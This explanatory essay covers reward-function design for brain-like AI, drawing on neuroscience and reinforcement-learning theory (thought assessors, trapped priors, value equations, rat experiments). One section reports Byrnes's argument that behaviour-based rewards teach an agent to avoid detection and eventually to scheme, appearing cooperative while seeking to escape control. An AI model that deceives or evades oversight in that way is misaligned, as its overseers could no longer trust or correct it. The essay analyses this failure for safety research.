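R(s) is the effective reward, which the agent actually receives in situation s. H is the inborn rule, which the designer has frozen. The raw sensation x includes signals from the body. z is the world model's current representation of the situation, and A is the learned assessor that turns z into a forecast.

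Suppose the woman in the café has an assessor that forecasts nausea on a scale from 0 to 1, and H subtracts five times that forecast from the reward for taste and nourishment. When the forecast is 0, a mouthful of soup gives her the usual reward of 6. The table shows what happens to the same mouthful, when she is equally hungry, after two kinds of learning.

| What has happened | What changed | Forecast A(z) | Reward R |
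|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Nothing | 0 | 6 |
| The soup once made her ill | A: the same thought of soup now predicts nausea | 0.4 | 4 |
| She has read that the kitchen failed a hygiene inspection | z: she now thinks of a dirty kitchen as she eats | 0.6 | 3 |

In the last row, the assessor hasn't learned anything new. It already forecast nausea at the thought of dirty kitchens, and the news brought that thought to mind during the meal. A frozen rule guarantees a reward of 6 for the same mouthful in the same state of hunger only if sensation and bodily state are its only inputs. If the rule also has a learned input, R generally changes when A or z does. It stays the same if the two changes cancel out or if H doesn't respond to the change in the forecast, as when a joke's level of arousal rises slightly but stays within the range for laughter.

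A designer could try freezing A too. Byrnes suggests that evolution did this in geese. About 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow a nearby object, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. In his sketch, a crude inborn detector in the midbrain trains an assessor to recognise that object, and that training then stops permanently. He offers this as an exercise and says he hasn't read the literature on imprinting deeply.

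Even if the sketch is right, a frozen assessor still takes z as input. If the gosling's visual system later changed how it represents shapes, the same fixed connections could start responding to something other than its mother. To prevent this, a designer would also have to freeze the representation, and therefore at least part of the world model. Freezing the assessor would also preserve any mistake it had already learned, such as an attachment to a boot.

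### When a forecast confirms itself

So far the assessor has learned from reactions with some independent cause, but its forecasts can also produce the reactions they predict. If someone tells the woman that there is a large spider behind her, her heart races before she turns round, even though her inborn spider detector has detected nothing. When the steering subsystem has no strong evidence of its own, it produces whatever level of arousal the assessor forecasts, which Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode. This is often useful because preparing for danger or food in advance helps the body cope better when either arrives.

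The trouble is that the steering subsystem then returns the forecast to the assessor as the correct answer. A simple version of the assessor's learning rule is

A ← A + η(g − A)

where g is the answer the steering subsystem returns and η is the assessor's learning rate, here 0.5. Suppose the woman meets a harmless garden spider in her shed and the assessor forecasts arousal of 0.8. The steering subsystem defers, so her arousal rises to 0.8 and g is 0.8. The error is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and nothing changes. She could meet a thousand harmless spiders in this way and still react to the next one at 0.8. If H also attaches a negative reward to this arousal, her critic will learn that the shed is a bad place, although nothing bad has ever happened there.

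She needs what Byrnes calls an override, in which the steering subsystem sets the reaction itself instead of using the forecast. If the override lowers her arousal to 0.1 while she is still looking at the spider, the error is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 and the forecast falls to 0.45. A second override lowers the forecast to 0.275.

Real brains are probably less rigid than this. Byrnes expects a weighted average more often than an all-or-nothing switch. If the forecast had 90% of the weight and direct evidence of safety, at 0, had the other 10%, g would be 0.72 and the forecast would fall from 0.8 to 0.76 after one meeting with the spider, so her fear would fade slowly. New information can also help without an override. If she sees that the spider is plastic, her forecast drops at once, and the assessor uses the later forecast to correct the earlier one. The error stays at zero only when deference is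 complete and her thoughts about the spider don't change.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes connects this loop to what the blogger Scott Alexander called "trapped priors" in 2021. A prior is an expectation that someone brings to new evidence, and it is trapped when it distorts the evidence that ought to correct it. For example, a man with a phobia of dogs may spend an hour with a calm dog and remember only terror. In Alexander's account, that terror can count as new evidence against dogs and make the phobia worse, whereas in the arithmetic above the forecast stays at 0.8.

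Exposure therapy can break the loop if it is long enough, or gentle enough, for the person to calm down while the feared thing is still present. Byrnes uses a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished and did not return. Byrnes thinks an inborn circuit eventually shut off a draining alarm because nothing was happening. The assessor was still predicting terror, so it then received a large error to learn from. The story is one man's recollection, and Byrnes doesn't identify the circuit. More often, therapists start with something mild, such as a photograph of a dog, and build up.

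For a designer, the conditions for deferring and overriding would be part of H. If the designer froze a rule that overrides too rarely, the agent would be left with fears or likings that no experience could correct. These might look like stable values, but they would depend on whatever the assessor learned first.

### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that learned signals are useful inputs to the reward function. Suppose H has no learned inputs and gives a negative reward when a large spider is in view. The agent sees a spider and closes its eyes. At first its critic still expects something bad, because a hidden spider has so much in common with a visible one. But no negative reward arrives, so the expectation fades and the agent learns that closing its eyes solves the problem. If a learned assessor feeds H, believing that a spider is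 nearby brings a negative reward even when the agent's eyes are closed, so the agent still has a reason to deal with the spider.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes distinguishes more broadly between "behaviorist" and thought-based reward functions. A behaviorist reward function depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world, while a thought-based one also depends on what the agent is thinking. Almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, but he believes that human social drives are thought-based.

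Byrnes wants thought-based rewards because behaviour-based ones can't distinguish honesty from undetected dishonesty. Developers who try to penalise an agent for lying can only penalise the lies they detect, so the training rewards are exactly the same as they would be if the penalty were for getting caught. Byrnes expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught and eventually to scheme, which means appearing cooperative while it looks for chances to escape control. A thought-based reward could respond to the agent's awareness that it was deceiving someone, whether or not anyone found out.

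Byrnes uses pride as an example of thought-based rewards in people. A man whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when he wears a pair while alone, because he imagines what they would think. Compassion for someone far away works similarly. Byrnes considers thought-based rewards necessary if developers use reinforcement learning at all, but not sufficient. Curiosity also rewards what happens inside the agent, but he thinks it makes misalignment worse.

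Thought-based rewards lose some of the stability that made freezing the innate reward function attractive. The robot's programmers could keep that stability by training a network to recognise comfort from camera images, freezing it and counting it as part of the reward function. The same images would then always produce the same reward, whatever the robot had learned since. The network might still misjudge new situations, and the robot might learn to exploit its mistakes.

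Even without an assessor, a reward for thoughts can't have that guarantee while the agent's way of thinking is still developing. Suppose a curiosity drive gives the agent a reward equal to the size of its prediction error, |observation − prediction|. The formula never changes, but the agent gets a reward of 5 for an event that surprises it and 0 for the same event once it can predict it.

An agent also has some control over its own thoughts, so it can get a thought-based reward by directing its attention. Byrnes guesses that a typical person imagines other people's approval about 10,000 times a day for the small reward it brings. This matters to a designer, since an agent could learn to imagine having helped someone because the thought is pleasant. Byrnes thinks real approval feels better than imagined approval, which gives people some reason to earn it.

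Byrnes sees an advantage in the lost precision. An agent with learned inputs to its reward tends to pursue what he calls "a diffuse soup of things similar to" the original reward, so it fits the original rule less exactly and may exploit fewer of the rule's loopholes. That would appeal more to a designer who distrusts the reward function than to one who trusts it and froze it to keep the agent's goals predictable.

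### The evidence, and other explanations

One uncontroversial part of this account is that the brain learns to trigger inborn reactions in advance. For example, rats learn to freeze at a tone that precedes a shock, and people salivate before they eat. Byrnes's more distinctive claims are that the brain contains many predictors, each trained by its own inborn signal, and that their predictions can generate primary reward as well as influence the critic.

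The evidence for many separate training signals is suggestive. Marblestone points out that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. In mice, Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) found that two groups of amygdala neurons, already distinct in the embryo, came to respond in different circumstances and connected to different targets. This is the sort of wiring Byrnes's model requires, but it doesn't show that each group learns to forecast a particular signal from the hypothalamus. Byrnes says he doesn't have very solid evidence either way.

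Showing that forecasts produce reward is harder. They might do so in people with a lasting fear of harmless spiders, because ordinary reward learning should eventually correct a fear held only in the critic. The fear could also last in the critic alone if people avoid spiders and so never learn that they are harmless. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep an animal in contact with a harmless object it fears and measure the reward signal separately from the expectation, which is difficult because the same neurons often carry both.

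No one has confirmed the rule for laughter either. Marblestone writes that researchers have found the relevant circuits in tickled rats. Byrnes claims less in his account, last revised in December 2024. He accepts that researchers have located a midbrain area involved in rat laughter, but says he could not find the neurons that apply the rule. Destroying one small nucleus in the hypothalamus cut rodents' laughter to less than a tenth. Byrnes suspects that this nucleus handles defence and supplies the sense of danger, or that the operation damaged neighbouring cells. Researchers have better evidence that the basic machinery for play lies outside the cortex, since rats without a cortex play much as other rats do.

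The rule is also flexible enough to fit many different observations. Byrnes originally required evidence of being in a social situation, but dropped this because, combined with his theory of autism, it implied that autistic people should never laugh. He concedes that readers could fairly accuse him of special pleading when he explains away counterexamples. There are also competing explanations of laughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* discusses the view that laughter is a play signal alongside three older theories, which attribute it to superiority, relief or incongruity. Marvin Minsky proposed in 1980 that jokes help the mind learn to block faulty lines of thought. His theory would also explain why a joke stops being funny once there is nothing left to learn from it, so worn-out jokes are weak evidence for Thought Assessors.

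In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes the basic predictors in his theory as "rock-solid in my mind" and his circuits for particular social drives as much more speculative. Marblestone finds the theory promising but says nobody has fully worked it out, either as biology or as an algorithm. He thinks testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

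Innate drives could also attach to learned concepts in other ways, or depend less on learned signals than Byrnes supposes. He acknowledges that one could respond to the symbol grounding problem by dropping the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch. If the concept of an insult were innate, the genome could connect it directly to a drive, and freezing the innate circuitry would protect more of a person's values.

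Ullman, Harari and Dorfman offered a different kind of solution in 2012. In their computer model of infant learning, a simple inborn detector responds when one object makes another move. The system uses this signal to learn to recognise hands, then uses hands to learn where people are looking. Because the inborn signal shapes the concept, the system already has a label for what it has learned, but a reward that used the label would still depend on learning.

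A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives culture and deliberate reasoning a much larger role. The commenter argues that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering without objecting to slavery, while some people today care strongly about distant strangers because they absorbed moral arguments that hardly anyone made before the eighteenth century. This history doesn't rule out Byrnes's model, which allows other inborn signals to weaken or reverse a person's reaction to someone else's pain. But if the commenter is right, people acquire much of their morality through the world model and store it in the critic, so freezing the innate reward function would not keep it from changing.

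## Why the critic changes when the world model changes

A moral argument can change what a person wants without bringing any food, warmth or pain, and so can ordinary news. Suppose the owner of the café promises the woman a free bowl of soup every day for as long as the café stays open. She then reads in the local paper that the landlord may end the lease. The promise is now worth less to her, although the soup is just as good and her innate reward function hasn't changed. If she is patient, even a small daily risk that the café will close can halve the promise's value.

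### The value equation

The temporal-difference rule corrects a critic one step at a time. If the world and the agent's behaviour stay the same for long enough, the corrections average out to zero. At that point the estimate for each situation equals the reward there plus the discounted estimate for whatever comes next:

V = r + γPV

Here V is a list of estimates, one for every situation the agent can be in, and r is the matching list of rewards. P is a table of probabilities. Its entry for situations s and s′ is the chance that an agent now in s will be in s′ one step later. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives

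V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

Freezing the innate reward function keeps r fixed if the function has no learned inputs. The discount factor γ is also constant, but P can still change, and V generally changes with it.

P depends on the world model, which contains the agent's beliefs about where each action leads, and on the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. Suppose lunch at the café is one step from the street corner and worth 6, nothing else nearby is worth anything, and γ is 0.9. The corner is then worth 5.4 to a woman who always goes in and 2.7 to one who goes in half the time. An agent that changes its policy can therefore end up with different values even if its beliefs and reward function stay the same.

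### The successor representation

The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced the term that multiplies r, in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993), and called it the successor representation. Its meaning is easier to see when it is written as a sum:

(I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

P² holds the chances of being in each situation two steps from now, P³ the chances three steps from now, and so on. Each entry of the total is therefore the number of times an agent starting in one situation can expect to visit another, with later visits counting for less. To get V, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each situation by the reward there and adds the results.

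This separates how rewarding a situation is from how often the agent expects to be in it. A large lunch lowers only the reward for soup, while news about the lease changes only the expected visits.

The free soup needs only one situation, in which the promise still holds. It pays a reward of 1 a day and lasts until the next day with probability p. If it ends, all reward ends with it. The value is today's bowl plus the discounted chance of being in the same position tomorrow, V = 1 + γpV, so

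V = 1/(1 − γp)

With γ = 0.99, the promise is worth 100 if the woman is certain it will last. If she comes to believe there is a 1% chance each day of losing it, the value falls to 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50. Each bowl still brings a reward of 1, but the discounted number of bowls she expects has halved.

| Believed chance of keeping the promise each day | Value if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
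| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 |

The same news matters much less to an impatient agent. With γ = 0.9, most of the value comes from the next couple of weeks, and a daily risk of 1% reduces the total by only 8%. This is a problem for designers because an agent running a long research programme has to care about distant results, and the more patient an agent is, the more its values depend on beliefs that it will keep revising.

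### How far a value can move

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much a given change in P can change V. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to work out how well an agent could judge its behaviour using an imperfect model of its environment. The same reasoning applies to an agent's beliefs before and after it learns something.

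Let ε be the largest amount of probability that the new beliefs shift from some next situations to others, whatever situation the agent starts in. For the lease, ε is 0.01. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and R. A common modern form of the lemma is

|V_new − V_old| ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)²

The bound comes from comparing two copies of the agent that start in the same state and follow the same policy, one in the old world model and the other in the new one. At each step, the chance that their paths separate is at most ε. After t steps, the chance that they have separated is at most tε, and once they have, their rewards can differ by up to R at every step. Adding up γᵗ × tε × R over all future steps gives the bound.

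For the free soup the bound is 99, which is almost useless because the promise was worth only 100. The problem is the term tε, which stands for a probability but reaches 2 after 200 days.

Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr corrected this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). Two paths that separate with probability ε at each step are still together after t steps with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the chance that they have separated is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which never exceeds 1. With that in place of tε, the sum becomes

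|V_new − V_old| ≤ γεR/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))]

For the free soup, this limit is 49.75, which equals the fall from 100 to 50.25. Because the soup example reaches the limit, no smaller limit could hold in general.

The bound describes the worst case, and much of what an agent learns has no effect on its values. If the woman learns that she is more likely to pass one of two equally good cafés than the other, P changes but V doesn't. The bound also holds when an agent learns something and finds a new best plan, because if no policy's value can change by more than a certain amount, neither can the value of the best policy. But the lemma assumes a fixed list of situations, so it doesn't cover a concept shift, which can change that list.

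### Values that change by inference

The value equation gives the estimates that would fit an agent's beliefs, but a real critic's estimates may differ. A critic that learned only by the temporal-difference rule, and only from real events, would value the free soup at 100 until the café shut. A model-based agent can do better by working out the consequences of the news when it plans, or by training its critic on imagined events.

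Psychologists test whether animals make this kind of inference with a procedure called sensory preconditioning. A rat first hears two sounds in sequence, such as a clicker and then a tone, with no food. Later the tone comes with sugar pellets. When the experimenters then play the clicker alone, the rat looks for food, although the clicker has never come with any. The rat must have combined what it learned about the two sounds with what it learned about the tone and the pellets.

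Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, tested whether this depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. When the region was switched off during the final test, rats stopped responding to the first sound but still responded to the one that had come with food. They could still use a value stored from earlier experience (a cached value), but could not infer one from what they knew. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), rats with an impaired orbitofrontal cortex likewise responded about equally to the first sound and to a control sound, while normal rats responded differently to the two.

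The orbitofrontal cortex seems to help build the relevant part of the world model as well as use it. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* reports that inhibiting the region while rats were learning which sound followed which, before any food appeared, also abolished the later inference. In people, *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* similarly found that magnetic stimulation from outside the skull, compared with sham stimulation, impaired responses that relied on inferred outcomes but spared those that relied on experienced ones.

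These experiments show that new knowledge can change how an animal treats something that never brought it reward, but not that the critic's stored values have changed. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested for stored value by giving rats levers that only played a two-second sound. Rats will usually work for a sound that has been paired with food, even after the food has lost its appeal, so lever-pressing is a reasonable sign that the sound has a value of its own.

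The rats pressed for the sound that had been paired with pellets. They pressed very little for the sound that had preceded it, no more than for a control. But they went to the food port when the experimenters later played that earlier sound, so they had learned the connection. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes a 2020 follow-up in which the rats still would not work for the earlier sound, even after more pairings of the two sounds.

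In a second experiment, Sharpe and colleagues reversed the order of training, so the rats learned about the pellets before they heard the two sounds together. The rats then worked for the earlier sound of the pair about as readily as for the one that had come with food. The temporal-difference rule explains the difference between the experiments, because it can pass value back to the earlier sound only if the later one already has value when the two are paired, as the smell of soup did when it made the street corner attractive.

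An agent's knowledge can therefore change its choices immediately, before its stored values change. Sharpe and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that the earlier sound made the rats expect food without giving them access to the food's value. If so, going to a food port might be a poor measure of value, even inferred value.

Byrnes describes a similar gap in himself. He has never taken cocaine and is sure it would give him intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent. He suggests that his critic learns a lot from experience and almost nothing from hearsay. If so, an agent's critic need not respond to every belief about future reward. News about a lease is different because it changes how often the woman expects to have an experience she already values.

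Memory may also lead people to value things that never brought them reward. In *Preference by Association* (Wimmer and Shohamy, 2012), people learned to associate items with one another and then received money for some of them. Brain scans showed that the rewards reactivated memories of the items associated with the rewarded ones, and people were later biased towards choosing those items, which had never earned them money. Activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, predicted the bias. The value seems to have spread when people received the money, which looks more like a change in what the brain had stored than a calculation at the moment of choice.

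The two sets of results are hard to compare, since one comes from rats pressing levers and the other from people choosing between items. Any differences might come from the species, the task or the way value was measured. Inference can also be fast and automatic. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) conclude in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* that world models shape automatic reactions too, although theorists have tended to link world models with deliberate judgement and cached value with automatic reactions. If they are right, the woman's gut feeling about the café could change as soon as she puts down the newspaper.

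### Means and ends

In the lease example, the lower value is revision, because the woman wants soup as much as before. It is less clear that the spread of value by association is also revision. Medical Xpress, in *Study links hippocampus with unconscious bias* (2012), suggested that companies could use the effect Wimmer and Shohamy found by giving a new product the colours, logo or font of an old one. It added that racial prejudice might arise in a similar way. A logo can be a fair clue to quality, but a person who likes the product only because of its logo has come to like something that may do nothing for her.

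It matters whether the agent keeps its means separate from its ends. Suppose the woman values stamps on her loyalty card at 5 each because they lead to free soup, and the café then cancels the scheme. If she wants stamps purely as a means, she will stop caring about them when she reads the notice. If her critic has only a number attached to stamps, with no record of why, the number can only come down through experience. With a learning rate of 0.1 and nothing of value following a stamp, it falls to 4.5 after one useless stamp and to about 0.6 after twenty. The end result is the same in both cases, but in the second she acts as though stamps were worth having for their own sake until the number falls. Buying twenty bowls of soup she doesn't want does little harm, but an agent that controlled a factory could do much more before its estimate came down.

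Byrnes used to argue that the brain's algorithms make no deep distinction between a thought that appeals as a means and one that appeals as an end. When he got his first smartphone, he would take it out of his pocket to check Twitter, and only the thought of checking Twitter appealed to him. After a while, learning had made taking out the phone appealing in itself, and he found himself reaching for it without knowing why.

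In January 2026 he deleted this passage from his introductory series, saying that everything in it now seemed to him wrong, confused or redundant. It is unclear how much of the claim he has given up, so it shouldn't be taken as his current view. The smartphone story is still a recognisable description of how a habit forms.

Even in the original passage, Byrnes didn't think an artificial agent had to work this way. He imagined labeling each thing the agent liked with the reason it had come to like it. In the current version he suggests giving an agent a separate critic for each innate drive. Developers could then see that a plan appealed to the agent because of, say, curiosity, even if the plan was ten steps removed from anything that satisfied curiosity. This would show which drive the plan was supposed to serve, but not whether the plan still served it. Byrnes also considers it an open problem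 whether such readings would be reliable in a very powerful agent.

### A theorem about confusing the two

Mistaking means for ends can do much more harm than a delay. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for a simple case with three states. The agent usually has to wait a long time in an ordinary state with no reward before it can move to an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1 per step. The intermediate state leads to a goal state with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the ordinary state.

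A family holiday has roughly this structure. Suppose ordinary life lasts 100 days on average, packing takes a day and has a reward of -1, and the holiday lasts a day and has a reward of 1,000. The family then gets a total reward of 999 every 102 days on average, or about 9.8 a day. Packing has a negative reward but a high value, because the holiday comes next.

Suppose someone builds an agent to help the family but mistakes some of that value for reward, so that the agent gets 50 for each day of packing. Completing the cycle gives it 1,050 every 102 days, or about 10.3 a day, while packing forever gives it 50 a day. It therefore packs forever, and the family gets −1 a day, the worst possible average.

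Marklund and colleagues define the confusion in general terms. Ignoring differences of scale and starting point, the mistaken reward function r̂ is a mixture of the true reward and the value of each situation under the best policy, V*:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

β (0 < β ≤ 1) measures the degree of confusion. They prove that even a small fixed β leads to the worst outcome if the goal is rewarding enough and the wait in the ordinary state is long enough. The proof covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent cannot visit the most rewarding situations often and can easily repeat some valuable but unrewarding step on the way to them.

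This work concerns goals that an AI system learns from human choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method for learning rewards assumes that people weigh only the immediate reward of each option. If people also consider what each option will lead to, and the method compares single steps, then with unlimited data it learns V* plus a constant instead of the reward. Marklund and colleagues also discuss a 2018 study in which agents learned reward functions for Atari games, and those functions tended to reward progress towards a goal.

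A brain-like agent with a fixed innate reward function is in a better position because the rewards it receives can correct its value estimates. If it packed every day, it would receive −1 every day, and the temporal-difference rule would lower its estimate of packing until it did something else. The theorem applies more directly to a designer who tries to infer an agent's goals from its choices, or who copies its learned values into the reward function. Either designer could turn the agent's temporary belief about how to achieve its goals into a permanent goal.

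### Do values belong to the world model?

If learned values are themselves beliefs, we need a different way to distinguish revision from drift. Byrnes and John Wentworth debated this in the comments on Wentworth's essay *What is the alignment problem*. They agree that the brain has an innate reward function and that people learn something from its output, but disagree about what people learn.

The value equation is based on Byrnes's view that the value function is separate from the world model. He places the value function in the striatum and the world model in the cortex. An adult's world model may come to include a description of her own values, but that description is distinct from the values themselves, just as a description of her arm is distinct from her arm. Fish and young children presumably have values without any such description.

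Wentworth thinks that the brain learns a model of where its rewards come from, and that values are one of the hidden causes in that model. If reward often comes with sports cars, the brain explains this by supposing that sports cars are valuable. The model can also contain other causes, so a person may conclude that heroin produces reward by interfering with the reward signal, and that the pleasure is no evidence that heroin is worth having. Wentworth uses this to explain why people don't simply pursue whatever would bring them the most reward.

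*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about its values. This is meant to explain how people seem to learn about their own values in much the same way as they learn about anything else, even though what they ought to want doesn't seem to follow from any fact about the world. Byrnes starts from the same gap between facts and values. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that a cortex without the steering subsystem could learn what is the case but not what ought to be, and concludes that motivation has to come from outside the world model.

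Byrnes's main objection is that something in the brain has to decide which plan goes ahead. If that something is an entry in the world model labeled as the value function, then the entry has to exist, and the brain needs a way to attach the label to it. Wentworth replied that he still had many questions about this. His best guess was that the part of the world model that deals with values has a lot of inborn structure, which would make it less flexible than the rest.

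Wentworth changed his mind on a related point. People often knowingly act against their values, as when someone stays in bed and misses a train, an example Byrnes used elsewhere in the discussion. Wentworth tentatively concluded that neither a person's values nor her estimates of them can directly control her actions from moment to moment. That is a significant concession to Byrnes, though it leaves Wentworth's account of values intact. It also means that the two men sometimes use "value" for different things. The critic in a brain-like agent is whatever steers its choices, which in a person would include the desire to stay in bed.

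The disagreement affects what counts as drift. Another commenter proposed that a person has definite values at any moment and that reinforcement learning changes them over time. On that view, a person who stops wanting to be a lawyer has new values. Wentworth would usually say she has discovered that she never really valued being a lawyer. He predicts that such discoveries are typical and that real changes in values are unusual. He admits this prediction is hard to test, because most people don't track the difference.

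If he is right, much of what looks like drift in an agent's learned values is revision, and a designer would have less reason to prevent it. But an agent can be wrong about its values, just as it can be wrong about cafés, so a change it considers a discovery may still be a mistake. The people who might like a product for its logo could also believe they had discovered something about themselves.

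### Locating the critic and fixing its meaning

The rat experiments are some evidence that the critic is distinct enough to locate. Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex removed inferred values but left cached ones working, which would be surprising if one structure handled both in the same way. This fits with Byrnes's view that the value function is in the striatum, although the experiments don't establish where the cached values are. In an artificial agent, the critic could be a separate network, as in LeCun's design.

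The critic's meaning is harder to keep fixed, because the critic evaluates whatever the world model represents. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), argues that neither expected future reward nor the immediate reward of an outcome fully accounts for an agent's values. Those values can also lie partly in how the agent divides up the possibilities. A woman who thinks of lunch as a choice between soup and a sandwich will value her options differently from one who thinks of it as a choice between eating alone and eating with friends, even if both would get the same reward from every meal.

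AlphaZero avoids this difficulty because its critic evaluates board positions, and the board and the types of piece stay the same as AlphaZero learns. The critic of a brain-like agent would evaluate concepts that the agent had learned and was still revising.

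## Preferences and habits that do not follow the reward

New knowledge can change an agent's values while its rewards stay the same, and a change in rewards can leave its values as they were. After a large lunch, soup would bring the woman in the café much less pleasure, but she might still plan a trip to get some or walk to the café out of habit. A designer who freezes the innate reward function hopes that the fixed rule will keep governing what the agent wants. That depends on how closely learned preferences and habits follow the rewards the rule produces. Psychologists test this by changing an animal's needs and watching what it does before it can learn anything new.

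### The salt experiment

Water three times as salty as the sea disgusts a healthy rat. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught 12 rats to expect it. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, then a tube squirted the salty water into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

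Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever came out without any water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not made them keener on levers in general.

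At that point no rat had tasted the salty water while short of sodium. A critic that learned only by the temporal-difference rule would have kept its negative value for the lever until the rat tasted salt again and liked it. When the rats tasted it later that day, they showed signs of pleasure, but the lever became no more attractive than it already was. Several days later, with their sodium levels back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever.

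The reward from salt changes with the need for it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats in a normal state tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below baseline. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. A fixed rule can produce this reversal. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, with drive equal to the square of the distance from the set point, 2 units of salt give a reward of −4 to a rat that needs none. For a rat 3 units short, they lower drive from 9 to 1, which gives a reward of 8.

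The lever contained no salt, so the rats had to connect it with their new need. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have remembered the salty taste that followed the lever as well as how unpleasant it was. A memory of unpleasantness alone would have given them no reason to approach the lever. This may not require the cortex, since Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment in which rats without a neocortex still revalued what they had learned about salt when they needed it.

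In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes also considers the possibility that the rats had occasionally been slightly short of salt while growing up. Some of their feed was probably a little salty, so they could have learned that salt is good when they are short of it, then generalized to a much stronger salty taste. Byrnes prefers a different explanation, but this one would mean that the rats' state was less new to them than the experimenters intended.

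### A separate value for each need

An agent can adjust its values this quickly without planning. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain keeps a separate critic for each kind of reward and combines their estimates according to current needs. They start by dividing the reward into parts:

r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ might be the amount of food and r₂ the amount of water, while m₁ and m₂ are weights that reflect hunger and thirst. Each critic learns by the temporal-difference rule from its own kind of reward. The agent then adds up the critics' estimates, using the weights it has at that moment:

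V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Suppose the woman's critic for food gives the café's street corner a value of 6, and her critic for company gives it 4. If both weights are 1, the corner is worth 10. After a large lunch, the weight for food drops to 0.1 and the corner is worth 4.6, although neither critic has learned anything. A rat's salt critic might estimate that the lever leads to 2 units of salt. If the weight for salt is −2 in a healthy rat, the lever is worth −4. If salt deficiency raises the weight to 4, the lever is worth 8.

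The successor representation allows the same quick adjustment by storing how often the agent expects to visit each situation, but it needs much more memory than Reward Bases. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of reward, the successor representation stored 1,296 numbers and Reward Bases stored 108. The two performed about equally well.

Reward Bases reproduces the rats' sudden attraction to the salt lever, but only because Millidge and colleagues assume that rats have an inborn critic for salt, which keeps learning even when the rat doesn't need salt. The model can't adjust in the same way to a need that has no critic. To match other findings, Millidge and colleagues also let current needs affect the speed of learning, so that a well-fed animal learns less about food. The animal's food critic would then depend partly on how hungry the animal was during learning.

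The evidence from the brain is preliminary. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. If all the neurons encoded a single prediction error, their responses should have depended only on how much the monkey liked the predicted reward. In 7 of the 19, the response also depended on whether the reward was food or drink. Two neurons became markedly less active when a picture predicted the largest portion of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most of the neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of the two reward types, so the critics may not have fully separate circuits in the brain.

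Separate critics would be useful if developers wanted to remove a drive, as Byrnes suggests they might do with curiosity. They could set the curiosity critic's weight to zero, and everything the agent valued only out of curiosity would immediately lose its appeal. With a single critic, those things would keep their value until further experience reduced it.

The total can still be wrong when needs are about to change, because the model multiplies all future food by the agent's present hunger. A woman who planned by this rule just after eating would undervalue tomorrow's lunch and might not buy food for it.

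### Rats that had to taste first

When rats have to work for a reward, they often fail to adjust to a change in their bodily state. In the late 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and Gerard Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and tested them without rewards. Sugar water is more useful to a thirsty rat, but the rats favoured the action that had produced it only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson called this incentive learning. The animal has to consume a reward in a particular state to learn what it is worth in that state.

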